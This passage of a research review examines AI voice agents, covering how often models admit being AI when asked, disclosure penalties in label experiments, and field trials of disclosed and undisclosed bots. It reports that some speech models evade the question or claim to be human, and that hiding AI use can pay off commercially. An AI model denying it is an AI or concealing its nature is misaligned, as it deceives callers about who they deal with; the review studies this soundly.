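The middle row helps show whether models deny being an AI without being told to. Given only a role, the six speech models clearly admitted to being an AI between 10% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. The remaining answers were not necessarily lies, because the researchers counted evasive answers as failures along with flat claims to be human, such as "No, I'm Marcus — just a regular guy". Giving a model a name and a job is also arguably an instruction to answer as that person would.

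In the top row, which is the cleaner test, even the most forthcoming models failed to give a clear answer 9% to 25% of the time. Outside the laboratory, NDTV, summarising WIRED's tests, reports that Bland's agent also claimed to be human without being instructed to. There is good evidence that models sometimes hide that they are AI without being told to, but much less evidence on how often they deny it in real calls.

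Developers can evidently change how often a model admits to being an AI. In writing, OpenAI's GPT-4o admitted it in 13% of cases and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%. It is unclear whether models admit it less often in speech. The four models that *RealityTest* tested in both speech and writing did so 1 to 10 percentage points less often in speech, but the spoken and written questions differed. Gausen and colleagues turned the same written questions into speech and found that GPT-4o admitted it more often by voice. In speech, the way people phrased and spoke the question explained 37% of the variation in admissions, while the choice of model explained only 10%. Someone who gets an evasive answer therefore has some reason to ask again in different words.

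By a rough calculation, asking a voice agent whether it is an AI gives little protection at present. About a third of the spoken replies in *RealityTest* were direct questions. If 10% to 57% of those get a clear admission, then between 3% and 19% of suspicious people would learn the truth from their first question. Counting admissions in reply to indirect questions would raise this figure, and counting people who never become suspicious would lower it. The models also admitted being AI less often in scam scenarios than in customer service, and people asked least in scams.

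### Spoken and written persuasion

A voice agent that passes as human matters more if it can also change people's minds. The strong evidence that AI can do this comes from text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a written conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's political opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the conversation shifted opinions 52% more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that a frontier model was more persuasive than prepared, well-motivated experts, but warns that the results might not hold for speech.

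Voice agents could do better or worse than text. A voice conveys warmth and urgency that text lacks, but an agent can't deliver facts faster than it can talk. Recent well-powered experiments on human political messages found only a small advantage for video over text, which gives little support for a large effect.

The only controlled comparison of spoken and written AI here is a 2025 experiment by Voorveld and colleagues, which Gausen and colleagues cite as finding speech more persuasive than equivalent text. Its title attributes the gain to intonation that matches the structure of the information, and names human-likeness, perceived personalisation and brand attitude as outcomes. A slightly better attitude to a brand is weak evidence that speech could change someone's vote or persuade them to hand over savings.

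Field experiments are much larger, but they compare one voice with another. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, randomised 123,946 outbound calls and found no voice that worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one, and statements did better than questions. The speaker's apparent age made no overall difference, and gender mattered only in combination with tone. These effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product and the day of the week, so results from one sales campaign may not apply even to another sales campaign.

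## Label experiments: the same recording called human or AI

Label experiments can show what people think of AI because only the description of the recording changes. Comparing one voice with another, as Jia's team did on sales calls, can show only which voice people respond to.

Most of these experiments find that people rate a voice lower when they believe it is AI, but the size of the drop varies. In a study of 53 students, it was often more than half a standard deviation, and in one case well over a full standard deviation. In a study of 500 audiobook listeners, every effect was modest. The drop is probably small for a voice reading fiction and larger for a voice that offers advice or asks for money, though the evidence for the larger drop is much weaker.

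### Two voices and two labels

The full experiment pairs each kind of voice, human and synthetic, with each label, "human" and "AI". Half the labels are therefore false, and the researchers normally tell participants the truth at the end. For example, *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports the average trust score for all four combinations, though it tested written health information rather than voices.

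| | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Cost of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.67 | 3.56 | 0.11 |
| Written by AI | 3.92 | 3.78 | 0.14 |

Differences within a row come from the label, and differences within a column come from the text. Readers trusted the AI's text more than the human text, and they trusted both less when the label said "AI". The label lowered trust by about a fifth of a standard deviation for both kinds of text, which statisticians describe as having no interaction.

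Write HH for a human voice labelled human, HA for a human voice labelled AI, AH for a synthetic voice labelled human and AA for a synthetic voice labelled AI. Then the average effects are:

label effect = ½[(HH + AH) − (HA + AA)]

voice effect = ½[(HH + HA) − (AH + AA)]

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves AH − HA. So the label effect is larger than the voice effect when a synthetic voice labelled human outscores a human voice labelled AI, and smaller when the human voice labelled AI scores higher.

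Many researchers run only half of this design, usually by telling some people that AI made a piece of human work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that such studies can estimate the effect of a label but not of the actual source.

### Novels read aloud

In *The label effect in speech perception*, Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues had 200 participants rate short excerpts from novels, read either by a person or by an ElevenLabs voice clone. Each recording was labelled "human" or "AI-generated", and some labels were deliberately wrong. Participants rated human voices higher than clones. They also rated both kinds of voice higher when the label said "human", and rated clones labelled "human" higher than human voices labelled "AI-generated".

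The researchers take the reversal as a sign that a label can partly outweigh what listeners hear. But this is the AH − HA comparison again, so the reversal only means that the label effect was larger than the voice effect. The size of the voice effect depends on how good the clones are. Lavan's listeners could barely tell clones from people, and with clones like those the voice effect would be close to zero, so even a tiny label effect would produce the reversal. Kipp's abstract gives the direction of both effects but not their size, so the label effect could be anywhere from slight to large.

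Listeners can also rate a synthetic voice lower without recognizing it as synthetic. The Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* describes a test in which 75 people heard four human and four synthetic voices say the same sentence. They often mistook the synthetic voices for human but still found them less attractive on average.

Older participants in Kipp's experiment rated AI-labelled voices more positively than younger participants did, and the label made less difference to them. They may mind AI less, or they may hear voices differently. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2026) reports that a listener's age affects judgements of how human a voice is. Neither professional experience in communication nor earlier experience with AI voices affected the ratings.

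### Advice and requests

Fan and Liu (2025), in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, tested speech in which the speaker wanted something from the listener. They recruited 53 people at a Chinese university and told 26 that every clip was human and the other 27 that every clip was AI, but both groups heard a mix of human recordings and speech from a system called Seed-TTS. Each clip came with a short on-screen scenario, such as a colleague criticising a project or someone asking for a donation.

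Listeners who believed the speaker was human reported more trust and empathy, both on seven-point scales, and more willingness to follow advice and to donate. Fan and Liu report a difference of 1.16 points for trust and 1.25 for empathy, but these figures probably apply only to angry speech. Their statistical model let the label's effect vary with emotion and compared the other emotions with anger, and in such a model the main figure for the label is its effect in the comparison emotion. The empathy gap was 0.78 points smaller for sad speech, which would leave about 0.47 points. The label's effect on trust also varied, from 1.37 standard deviations for angry clips to 0.73 for sad ones and 0.57 for happy ones.

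The advice ratings differed by 14.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with no sign that emotion mattered. The donation result is the hardest to believe, because its effect size (r = 0.801) means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one told the recording was human would be more willing to donate at least 90% of the time. The equivalent figure for the trust effects, which are also large, is between 66% and 83%. Participants said how likely they were to donate but gave no money.

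Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only large differences reach statistical significance. With about 26 people in each group, the threshold is roughly 0.55 of a standard deviation. Fan and Liu had the materials for a full two-by-two analysis, but their published models leave out whether a clip was really human. People in a separate experiment had rated Seed-TTS about 4 out of 7 for naturalness and the human speakers about 5.5, so some listeners in the "human" group may have doubted the label, which would have made its effect smaller.

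### The audiobook experiment

The largest of these studies, *AI Voices and The Audiobook* (Ahrens-Schwabe and Kosch, 2025), found a much smaller effect. The researchers recruited 500 people who said they listened to audiobooks and assigned each to one of four groups. Every participant heard four one-minute excerpts, either all from professional German productions or all from ElevenLabs versions of the same passages, and rated the narrator's voice after each. The researchers told half of the participants beforehand that the voice was AI, whether or not it was, and told the rest nothing about it.

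In *Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues found only minute differences between human and synthetic narrators, and listeners' expectations about the narrator did not moderate their ratings. How much a listener liked using technology was the strongest predictor of how they rated one kind of narrator against the other, but it was still a weak one. Age had no systematic effect, unlike in Kipp's experiment.

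"Did not moderate" means that there was no statistical interaction, so the gap between human and synthetic narrators was about the same whether or not listeners had been told "AI". People told "AI" could still have given every narrator a slightly lower score. The label in the health experiment had that effect, also without an interaction. The audiobook abstract addresses this possibility only in its closing remark that all the effects were modest. An overall label effect may therefore exist, but one as large as Fan and Liu's would hardly count as modest.

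With 125 people in each group, a study like this would usually detect an overall label effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it would usually detect an interaction only if the label changed the gap between the narrators by about half a standard deviation. The finding on moderation is therefore weaker than you would expect from a sample of 500.

### The podcast experiment

In one small online experiment at the end of 2025, disclosure seemed to raise trust rather than lower it. Sixty people heard the same five-and-a-half-minute podcast, in which two synthetic hosts made with Google's NotebookLM discussed AI-generated videos in higher education. The researchers told one group that the episode was AI-generated and left the other to assume it was an ordinary podcast. They report that the informed group found the hosts more trustworthy and more expert, had more confidence in the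 content and felt less need to check it.

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.038), and with four tests, one significant result could easily be due to chance. The participants came from the personal networks of student assistants, and 52 of the 60 rated their familiarity with generative AI as high or very high. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger.

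A more serious problem is that the direction of the result is in doubt. On trustworthiness, the informed group averaged 3.11 and the other group 2.68. But according to the key under the results, 1 meant "fully agree" and 5 "fully disagree", so the higher number would mean less trust. On the need to check facts, the informed group averaged 2.00 and the others 2.57, which by the same key would mean the informed group felt more need to check. All four measures reverse. Either the key is wrong, or the experiment found an ordinary disclosure penalty and the paper misinterprets it. The numbers fit either possibility, so this experiment shouldn't count as evidence for or against a penalty.

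| Study | People | Comparison | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kipp and colleagues | 200 | "Human" against "AI-generated" | Lower ratings, size not given |
| Fan and Liu | 53 | "Human" against "AI" | Trust lower by 0.57 to 1.37 standard deviations, depending on emotion |
| Ahrens-Schwabe and colleagues | 500 | Told "AI" against told nothing | Modest at most |
| Podcast experiment | 60 | Told "AI" against told nothing | About 0.4 of a standard deviation on trust, direction unclear |
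| Written health information | not a voice study | "Human" against "AI" | Trust lower by about 0.2 of a standard deviation |

### Why the results disagree

Only the audiobook and podcast experiments in the table measured the disclosure penalty itself, because they told some listeners nothing. Kipp's team and Fan and Liu compared an "AI" label with a "human" one, which should give a bigger difference. Suppose people rate a narrator 5 if they believe it is human and 4 if they believe it is AI. If everyone accepts the labels, the average ratings under the two labels will differ by 1 point. But if 58% of listeners given no label take a clone for a person, as in one of Lavan's experiments, their average rating will be 4.58, and labeling the clone as AI will lower it by only 0.58.

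This makes the audiobook result less surprising but can't fully explain it. Even if only 41% of listeners took the voice for human, as with Lavan's generic voices, about two-fifths of the gap would remain when people were told nothing. People who aren't listening for fakes presumably doubt voices less often, so more of the gap would remain.

A label may matter more to people who hear several voices and know that only some are AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles written by humans. Those told that AI had written the profiles trusted the hosts less, but only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The same paper notes that when only some news items carry a warning, readers find the rest more credible. Labeling only some items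 can therefore lower trust in those items and raise trust in the others.

Comparison between the labels could explain the results of the two experiments on fiction. Judging from Kipp's abstract, each listener seems to have heard recordings with both labels, while each audiobook listener heard one kind of narrator and was told one thing about it. But Fan and Liu's participants also got a single label for everything they heard, and they showed the largest penalty of all, so comparison can't be the whole explanation unless that result is mostly due to chance.

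Genre can't explain why the two fiction experiments differ, since both used novels and ElevenLabs voices. It may explain why Fan and Liu's result differs from the others. Someone deciding whether to donate has good reason to wonder who is asking and why, while someone listening to a novel doesn't need to trust the narrator, who is reading another person's words.

What the researchers asked also matters, because a person can find a voice pleasant and still refuse to take the speaker's advice. The audiobook listeners rated a voice, while Fan and Liu's participants rated how much they trusted a speaker. ContentGrip's *Studio Resonate reveals the real impact of AI voices in advertising* reports that trust fell by 27% in an industry test of advertisements when listeners expected AI voices.

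The penalty was largest for the shortest clips, which were single sentences, and modest for the four minutes of audiobook. Length may explain the difference, because people who have heard more of a voice have more to judge it by than the label, but no study seems to have varied length while holding everything else constant.

**Experience.** Audiobook listeners may care about performance and judge what they hear. Kipp's finding that experience with AI voices made no difference counts slightly against this, although people who know AI voices may not know audiobooks. Attitudes seem to matter more than familiarity. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper about research summaries, reviews evidence that people with a positive view of AI lose less trust when they learn that someone used it.

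**Wording.** "AI-generated" can mean that software read a human's text aloud or that software did everything. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing, readers give lower ratings to headlines labelled "AI-generated" partly because they assume that no human was involved. The study's results suggest that not all disclosures lower trust. Fan and Liu propose saying "AI-assisted" instead, but they didn't test it, and it would be misleading for a fully synthetic voice.

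Explaining why AI was used may work better than softening the wording of the label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu on AI-generated news pictures. People responded more favourably when told that the picture protected someone's privacy than when told that it saved money or when given only a plain disclaimer. The generated pictures still lowered trust in the news organisation compared with photographs. For voices, the equivalent would be a notice that a synthetic voice protects a witness or belongs to a person who can no longer speak.

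None of these explanations accounts for every result. The simplest reading is that the label has a small effect on ratings of a voice reading fiction, which Kipp's design could detect and the audiobook study could have missed. Fan and Liu's figures would then reflect a real penalty, exaggerated by a small sample. To test the other explanations, researchers could play the same excerpts to new listeners with a "human" label, an "AI" label or no label, and have only half of the listeners hear more than one kind of voice.

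### What causes the penalty

The most extensive research on the penalty concerns people who use AI at work. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she had graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. For comparison, the label in the health experiment lowered trust by about 3%.

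Schilke and Reimann also measured trust in a different target, the person or firm that used the AI. A listener who learns that a narrator is synthetic might rate the voice as highly as before but think less of the publisher, and the audiobook ratings wouldn't capture that.

People might trust AI work less because they think it took less effort, because a machine has no feelings behind its words, because they expect mistakes, or because they feel someone is trying to fool them. These explanations lead to different predictions, so some of the evidence can distinguish between them.

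Fear of mistakes may not be the main reason people react badly to AI labels, since that fear should make them think less of the work itself. *LLM or Human?* describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its label mentioned AI, but thought creators who used AI were less qualified and less hard-working. In the health experiment, readers trusted the AI's text more than the human text, yet the AI label still lowered their trust, so poor quality can't have been the cause there. Fear of mistakes may matter more when a voice gives medical or financial advice, because listeners can't easily judge the content.

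The evidence on feeling is mixed. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which AI wrote every sympathetic reply, and the researchers labelled the replies "human" or "AI" at random. People found replies labelled "human" more empathetic, but the more they suspected that AI had edited one of these replies, the less empathetic they found it. Suspecting more AI involvement may have lowered their ratings, but the researchers did not control those suspicions, so people may instead have suspected AI because a reply seemed cold.

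*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another experiment, in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but not when they believed the reply came from AI. When both kinds of reply had accurate labels, people felt equally heard by either. In this experiment, knowing that a reply came from AI reduced the feeling by about as much as the AI's wording increased it.

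In Fan and Liu's experiment, the gap in empathy between speech labeled human and speech labeled AI was much smaller for sad speech than for angry speech. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that people empathize less with a machine because it can't mean what it expresses. If that were the reason, the gap should be largest when the voice sounds sad and asks for sympathy. Perhaps people assume that an angry person has a reason, but see no reason for a machine to be angry. The study had 53 participants, so the pattern may not replicate, but it is the only evidence from voices that directly tests the lack-of-feeling explanation.

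Schilke and Reimann theorize more broadly that disclosure makes a person's conduct seem improper. For *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they asked 130 people about an acquaintance who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who objected described the practice as unusual, as avoiding work and as insincere, which the researchers call problems of typicality, commitment and authenticity. In a later experiment, disclosure lowered people's ratings of all three, and lower ratings went with lower trust. Schilke and Reimann think that people first notice that using AI is unusual, and only then question the person's commitment and sincerity.

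The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because the questions suggested many of the answers. The researchers defined one kind of legitimacy as being "seen as common practice", and participants replied that using ChatGPT "isn't something that is common practice". Another question used the word "sincere", and people answered that relying on AI could seem insincere. A language model then scored the replies, and the researchers checked its scores. The experiment avoids this problem, but it varied disclosure and only measured the three perceptions, so it can't rule out that people who had already lost trust in someone rated them lower on everything.

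A larger project on creative writing also points to authenticity. According to the trade summary *The authenticity penalty* (2026), readers in 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants valued a piece less when they believed AI had helped create it, even if a person had worked with the AI. Schilke and Reimann also tested milder disclosures, such as that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it, and trust still fell. This suggests that people mind more than the missing effort, since AI proofreading replaces little of the writer's work.

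The effects in the audiobook experiment may have been small partly because a human wrote the book and only the voice was synthetic. Listeners who care mainly about the author's sincerity would have had little reason to object.

If people object to AI because it is unusual, the loss of trust should shrink as AI becomes common. The researchers say in a University of Arizona article that it is unclear whether this will happen. So far, familiarity doesn't seem to prevent the loss, since Reimann says that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often.

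### Telling people, and being found out

Feeling deceived can't explain the trust penalty in most label experiments, because participants learn about the AI before they hear or read anything. But it can add to the penalty. Schilke and Reimann compared people who disclosed their use of AI with people who were exposed by someone else, for example through an AI detector. Exposure, which Schilke calls "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned", reduced trust more than disclosure did.

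*Unspectacular Feed* reports that trust fell whether someone chose to disclose their AI use or had to. If people rewarded candour, they should have been more forgiving when the disclosure was voluntary. Schilke's explanation is that people credit the openness but hold the AI use against the person, and the second effect is stronger.

This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, since they lose no trust unless they are caught. Suppose a firm loses 18% of its investors' trust by disclosing, as in the advertising experiment, and would lose 30%, a figure invented for this example, if it were exposed. Hiding the AI then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 18 ÷ 30, or 60%. Listeners won't detect a good voice clone that often by ear alone. Exposure would more often come from an employee, a journalist or the voice agent itself, if a caller asks whether it is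 an AI. Schilke and Reimann argue that the threat of exposure can encourage people to disclose, but only with strict enforcement.

Schilke and Reimann's examples come from grading, job applications, advertising and design, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison with voices. Being fooled by a voice might feel worse, because the listener thought they were talking to a person, or it might matter less if the call was only about a delivery. Researchers who use false labels could test this with little extra work, because they already have to tell participants at the end that some "human" recordings were synthetic. They could then ask participants to rate the speaker again.

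## Phone-call and game experiments: what people do when told a voice is AI

People in label experiments lose nothing by giving a voice a low rating. Experiments with real phone calls or games played for money measure what people do, such as hang up, buy or take a risk. Their results vary even more than the ratings do. On one set of sales calls, disclosing that the voice was AI reduced sales by about four-fifths. On a set of freight calls, disclosure made more conversations end early but had no detectable effect on how many drivers were willing to take the load. In a game where an AI partner spoke in a copy of the player's own voice, telling players that the partner was an AI did not make them trust it less.

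### Loan calls

The best-known figure comes from an experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) with a Chinese financial company that phoned customers to offer loan renewals. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a call from an employee or a voice bot. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a bot cut purchases by 79.7%.

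That is a relative fall, so if undisclosed bots had sold to 20 of every 100 customers, disclosed bots would have sold to about 4. Inexperienced employees sold about a quarter as much as undisclosed bots, so disclosed bots did roughly as well as novices, even though undisclosed bots using the same sales pitch had matched the company's better staff. According to Luo and colleagues, customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended the call sooner and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The fall in sales remained after the researchers accounted for people who hung up or never answered.

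Customers who had used AI before reacted less strongly, and so did customers who learned late that the voice was AI. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, lists the disclosure timings as never, at the start, after the conversation and after the purchase. Late disclosure protects sales because the customer has already heard the offer and formed a view of it. Disclosure after the purchase is of little use to a customer who would have wanted to know before buying.

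Late disclosure may also have harms that don't appear in a single call. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, point out that Luo's team measured only one response, given within about a minute. A customer who learns afterwards that the caller was AI is a little like the people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments who found out from someone else. Those people lost more trust than people who knew from the start.

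### Freight calls

YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, uses a voice bot to phone drivers and ask whether they want a particular job. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of this call. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the calls took place in 2022 or earlier.

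In the plain version, the bot greeted the driver and called itself "the dispatcher". In the disclosed version, it first introduced itself as 智能客服, literally "intelligent customer service", and then still called itself the dispatcher. Three other versions made the bot sound more human without the disclosure. One used interjections such as "well", "mm-hmm" and "super", another used fillers such as "so, um" and "that, uh", and a third used both. The last version used both and included the disclosure.

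Disclosure reduced the probability of a response by 11.1 percentage points, from about 85% to 74%, according to the regression tables in Xu and colleagues' online appendix. The "around 11% reduction" in the paper's abstract is therefore in percentage points, and the relative fall was 13%. Drivers had to pick up the phone before they could hear the disclosure, so a "response" presumably means that the driver talked to the bot and didn't just hang up.

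| Version of the call | Responded | Willing to take the load | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% | 35% | 50% |
| Plain, disclosed | 74% | 36% | 47% |
| Interjections | 91% | 46% | 52% |
| Fillers | 92% | 55% | 61% |
| Interjections and fillers | 92% | 49% | 59% |
| Interjections and fillers, disclosed | 87% | 50% | 57% |

(The percentages are calculated from the regression estimates, with about 1,780 drivers in each group.)

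Disclosure reduced the share of drivers who talked to the bot by 11 points, but the second column shows that the share of all drivers willing to take the load hardly changed, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4. Of the drivers who did talk to the bot, about 49% were willing after disclosure, compared with 42% without it. The simplest explanation is that most of the drivers who left when they heard the disclosure would have turned down the load anyway.

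"Willing" is a broad category, though. Judging by the sample sizes in the appendix, only about 265 of the 10,703 drivers analysed showed high intention, about 1,900 showed medium intention and about 2,850 showed low intention. The bot didn't close any deals either. When drivers asked about the price, it said someone would discuss it with them later.

The humanlike features made up for the loss from disclosure, but disclosure still lowered the response rate. A disclosed bot with both features got a response from 87% of drivers, slightly more than the plain undisclosed bot, though the difference could easily be chance. The same humanlike bot without disclosure got 92%, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, describes the improvement as similar with and without disclosure, which is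 true of willingness to take the load but not of the response rate.

Disclosure roughly halved the odds that a driver would respond, for both the plain and the humanlike bot. The odds fell from about 5.7 to 1 to 2.8 to 1 for the plain bot, and from about 12 to 1 to 6.6 to 1 for the humanlike one. The response rate fell by 11 percentage points for the plain bot and only about 5.5 for the humanlike one, mostly because fewer drivers were reluctant to respond to the humanlike bot. Adding "um" to a disclosed bot therefore brings more responses, but disclosure still reduces the odds of a response by about the same proportion.

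YunYou later adopted the humanlike features. Among 572 drivers who received calls both before and after the change, the response rate rose by about 7 points and willingness by about 12. There was no comparison group, so other changes on the platform could have contributed.

### Why the losses differ

The 79.7% figure is for sales, which come at the end of a call, while the 11% figure is for responses, which come at the beginning. In the freight experiment, the closest measure to a purchase is willingness to take the load, and disclosure had no detectable effect on it. The margin of error allows for a relative loss of at most about 7%. The results of the two experiments therefore differ by more than the headline figures suggest.

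Both companies were Chinese, so country can't be the reason. Both also called people about a service they might want, and Choi and colleagues describe the loan renewal as an attractive offer. But the bots asked for very different things. Luo's customers had to commit to a loan based on the call, while the drivers only had to say that their truck was free, and a person would handle the money.

The drivers also had more to lose by hanging up than loan customers, who can usually renew in some other way or do without. YunYou usually offers each load to about ten drivers and always has more drivers than loads, so a driver who refuses to talk to the bot risks losing paid work to another driver.

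People who already think a caller is a machine learn nothing new from disclosure. Many of the drivers may have thought so, because they seem to have had calls from YunYou's bot before the experiment, and the plain version of the bot spoke without hesitations. The customers in Luo's study were probably less prepared, which fits the finding that earlier experience with AI softened their reaction. The freight calls also took place a few years later, and people had been getting more and more automated calls in the meantime.

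Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. A researcher could do so by having the same bot make offers that differ only in how much the listener stands to gain, and telling some listeners but not others that it is AI. Until then, neither figure is a good estimate of how much disclosure would hurt another company. Both figures also come from scripted bots that are now several generations old.

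### Calls in which everyone knows

In a field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, they randomised 67,056 applications. About 60% of applicants were assigned to an interview with a voice agent called Anna AI, 20% to an interview with a human recruiter, and 20% to a choice between the two. Anna immediately said that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

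Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% got a job offer, against 8.70% of those assigned to a human, although the recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. The applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. Jabarian and Henkel add in the 2026 version of their paper that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The transcripts point to a possible reason: the AI covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, and the recruiters 5.5.

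Applicants didn't seem to resent the AI much. They accepted 92.1% of offers after AI interviews and 93.6% after human ones, a gap that could be chance. They rated their likelihood of recommending the firm at 8.97 out of 10 after AI interviews and 8.84 after human ones. They found the AI less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% after human interviews). Only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it, and those who gave up on the AI in the first minute may well be among those who didn't.

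In 5% of the AI interviews the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and in another 7% the system failed. More applicants were probably reluctant than refused. Jabarian and Henkel also classify 12% of the AI interviews as disengaged, meaning the applicant was distracted or unresponsive, compared with 7% of the human ones. The applicant was unavailable in 14% of the AI interviews and 9% of the human ones. Some of these people may have found it easier to be rude to a machine.

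When applicants could choose, 78% took the AI interviewer, the strongest sign of acceptance in the study. But the procedure slightly favoured that choice, because the AI phoned applicants who hadn't chosen by a deadline, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Applicants who chose the AI had lower scores on the language and analytical tests, so some may have hoped that a machine would be more lenient.

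Every AI interview began with disclosure, so the experiment can't measure the disclosure penalty, and an undisclosed Anna might have done better still. It does show that a disclosed voice agent can do as well as people at a long conversation that matters to the person on the call. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the recruitment firm after the study ended.

Debt collection is a harder test because the caller wants something the listener would rather not give. Choi's team studied a Chinese lender whose AI callers had a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as artificial, so a disclosure would have told them little. The lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to four days of AI calls followed by human calls, and others to human calls throughout.

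By the fifth day after the due date, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but the conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 points less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and they broke more of the promises they made to it. Human callers closed most of the gap once they took over, but about 0.8 points remained almost a year later. Borrowers first called by the AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to pay late in each of the following twelve months.

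Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. The broken promises fit that explanation, but the AI callers were also worse at the job. They used fixed responses to seven kinds of answer, and 22% of their calls ended after a long silence. The experiment can't separate the effect of borrowers' attitudes to machines from the effect of this AI's poor conversation. Luo's undisclosed bots matched good salespeople, so a machine's limitations need not show in a short scripted call, but persuading someone to repay a debt probably takes more skill.

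Applicants and drivers mostly put up with a voice they knew was AI because they had to deal with it to get something they wanted, and they knew that a person would make the decision or settle the price. Borrowers had good reason to end the call. Luo's customers fit this explanation less well, since the offer was a good one, but people who get an unsolicited sales call may hang up before they learn that.

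A company might also reduce the loss by explaining why an AI is calling. Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered an experiment, *Justification for AI Use*, with 8,000 customers of a large technology company whose voice agent phones people to arrange appointments. Half were to hear an extra sentence on how the AI helps them, for example by getting them an earlier appointment. The registry lists no results yet.

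### A partner with the player's own voice

Unlike these experiments, *Digital Lyrebirds* used a voice designed to exploit the particular person on the line. *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022) describes an early version in detail. The researchers recruited 1,118 people in the United States and Canada through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each player phoned a free number and read a consent statement aloud. For some players, software cloned their voice from the recording within minutes, and their AI partner in the game then spoke in the cloned voice.

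The game comes from a 2006 experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg. In the original, a player who stays out gets $5, and so does the partner. If the player joins, the partner can either take $14 and leave the player nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives the partner $10 and gives the player $12 five times in six. Schanke's team adapted these payoffs, so the stakes were probably a few dollars. Before choosing, some players got a message from the partner, usually a promise to roll. The team took these messages from the human players in the original experiments.

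| Message before the choice | Players | Chose to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 | 68% |
| Spoken, standard male voice | 215 | 79% |
| Written | 109 | 83% |
| Spoken, clone of the player's own voice | 227 | 86% |

(The percentages are calculated from the regression in the paper. Each row except the written message combines players who were and weren't told about the AI.)

Trust was 7 points higher with the clone than with the standard voice, give or take about 7, so the true advantage could be anywhere from near zero to 14 points. Most of the difference between the clone and no message came from receiving a promise at all, and a written promise raised trust almost as much as the clone did.

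Overall, about 75% of players joined whether or not they were told that their partner was an AI, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Schanke and colleagues suspect that many players had already guessed. The voice clones were made from telephone recordings with 2018 software and sounded rough.

For the clone, the rate was 89.5% with disclosure and about 83% without it, calculated from the counts in the paper. The rise could be chance, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of 15, so any fall is probably small. Consistent with this, the 666 players in a follow-up experiment all knew that their partner was an AI but were still more likely to join when its voice was acoustically closer to their own.

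The abstract of *Digital Lyrebirds*, the final paper, reports the same two results and adds that the clone's effect grew with the clarity and quality of the audio. The authors think a similar voice makes the partner seem like the player's own kind of person. Voice cloning has improved a great deal since then, so current systems might produce a larger effect.

Other work on voices that resemble the listener's own is just beginning. Nautilus reported in July 2026 on a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, co-authored by Kimberly Hyun of the University of Cincinnati, in which people found such voices more persuasive. Greif (2024), in *Do You Trust Your Own Voice?*, registered another trust game with audio deepfakes to study how both the speaker and the listener behave.

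### When disclosure protects people

Disclosure can lower trust in every AI voice, or it can weaken the pull of a particular manipulative feature. These are separate effects, and only the second protects people from the feature. Write P for trust in a plain voice and F for trust in a voice with the feature, and add D when people know that the voice is AI. Then:

general loss = P − PD

protection = (F − P) − (FD − PD)

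F − P is how much the feature adds when people don't know the voice is AI, and FD − PD is how much it adds when they do. If disclosure removed the feature's effect completely, FD − PD would be zero. If disclosure makes people warier of everything, trust can fall a lot overall while the feature still adds as much as before.

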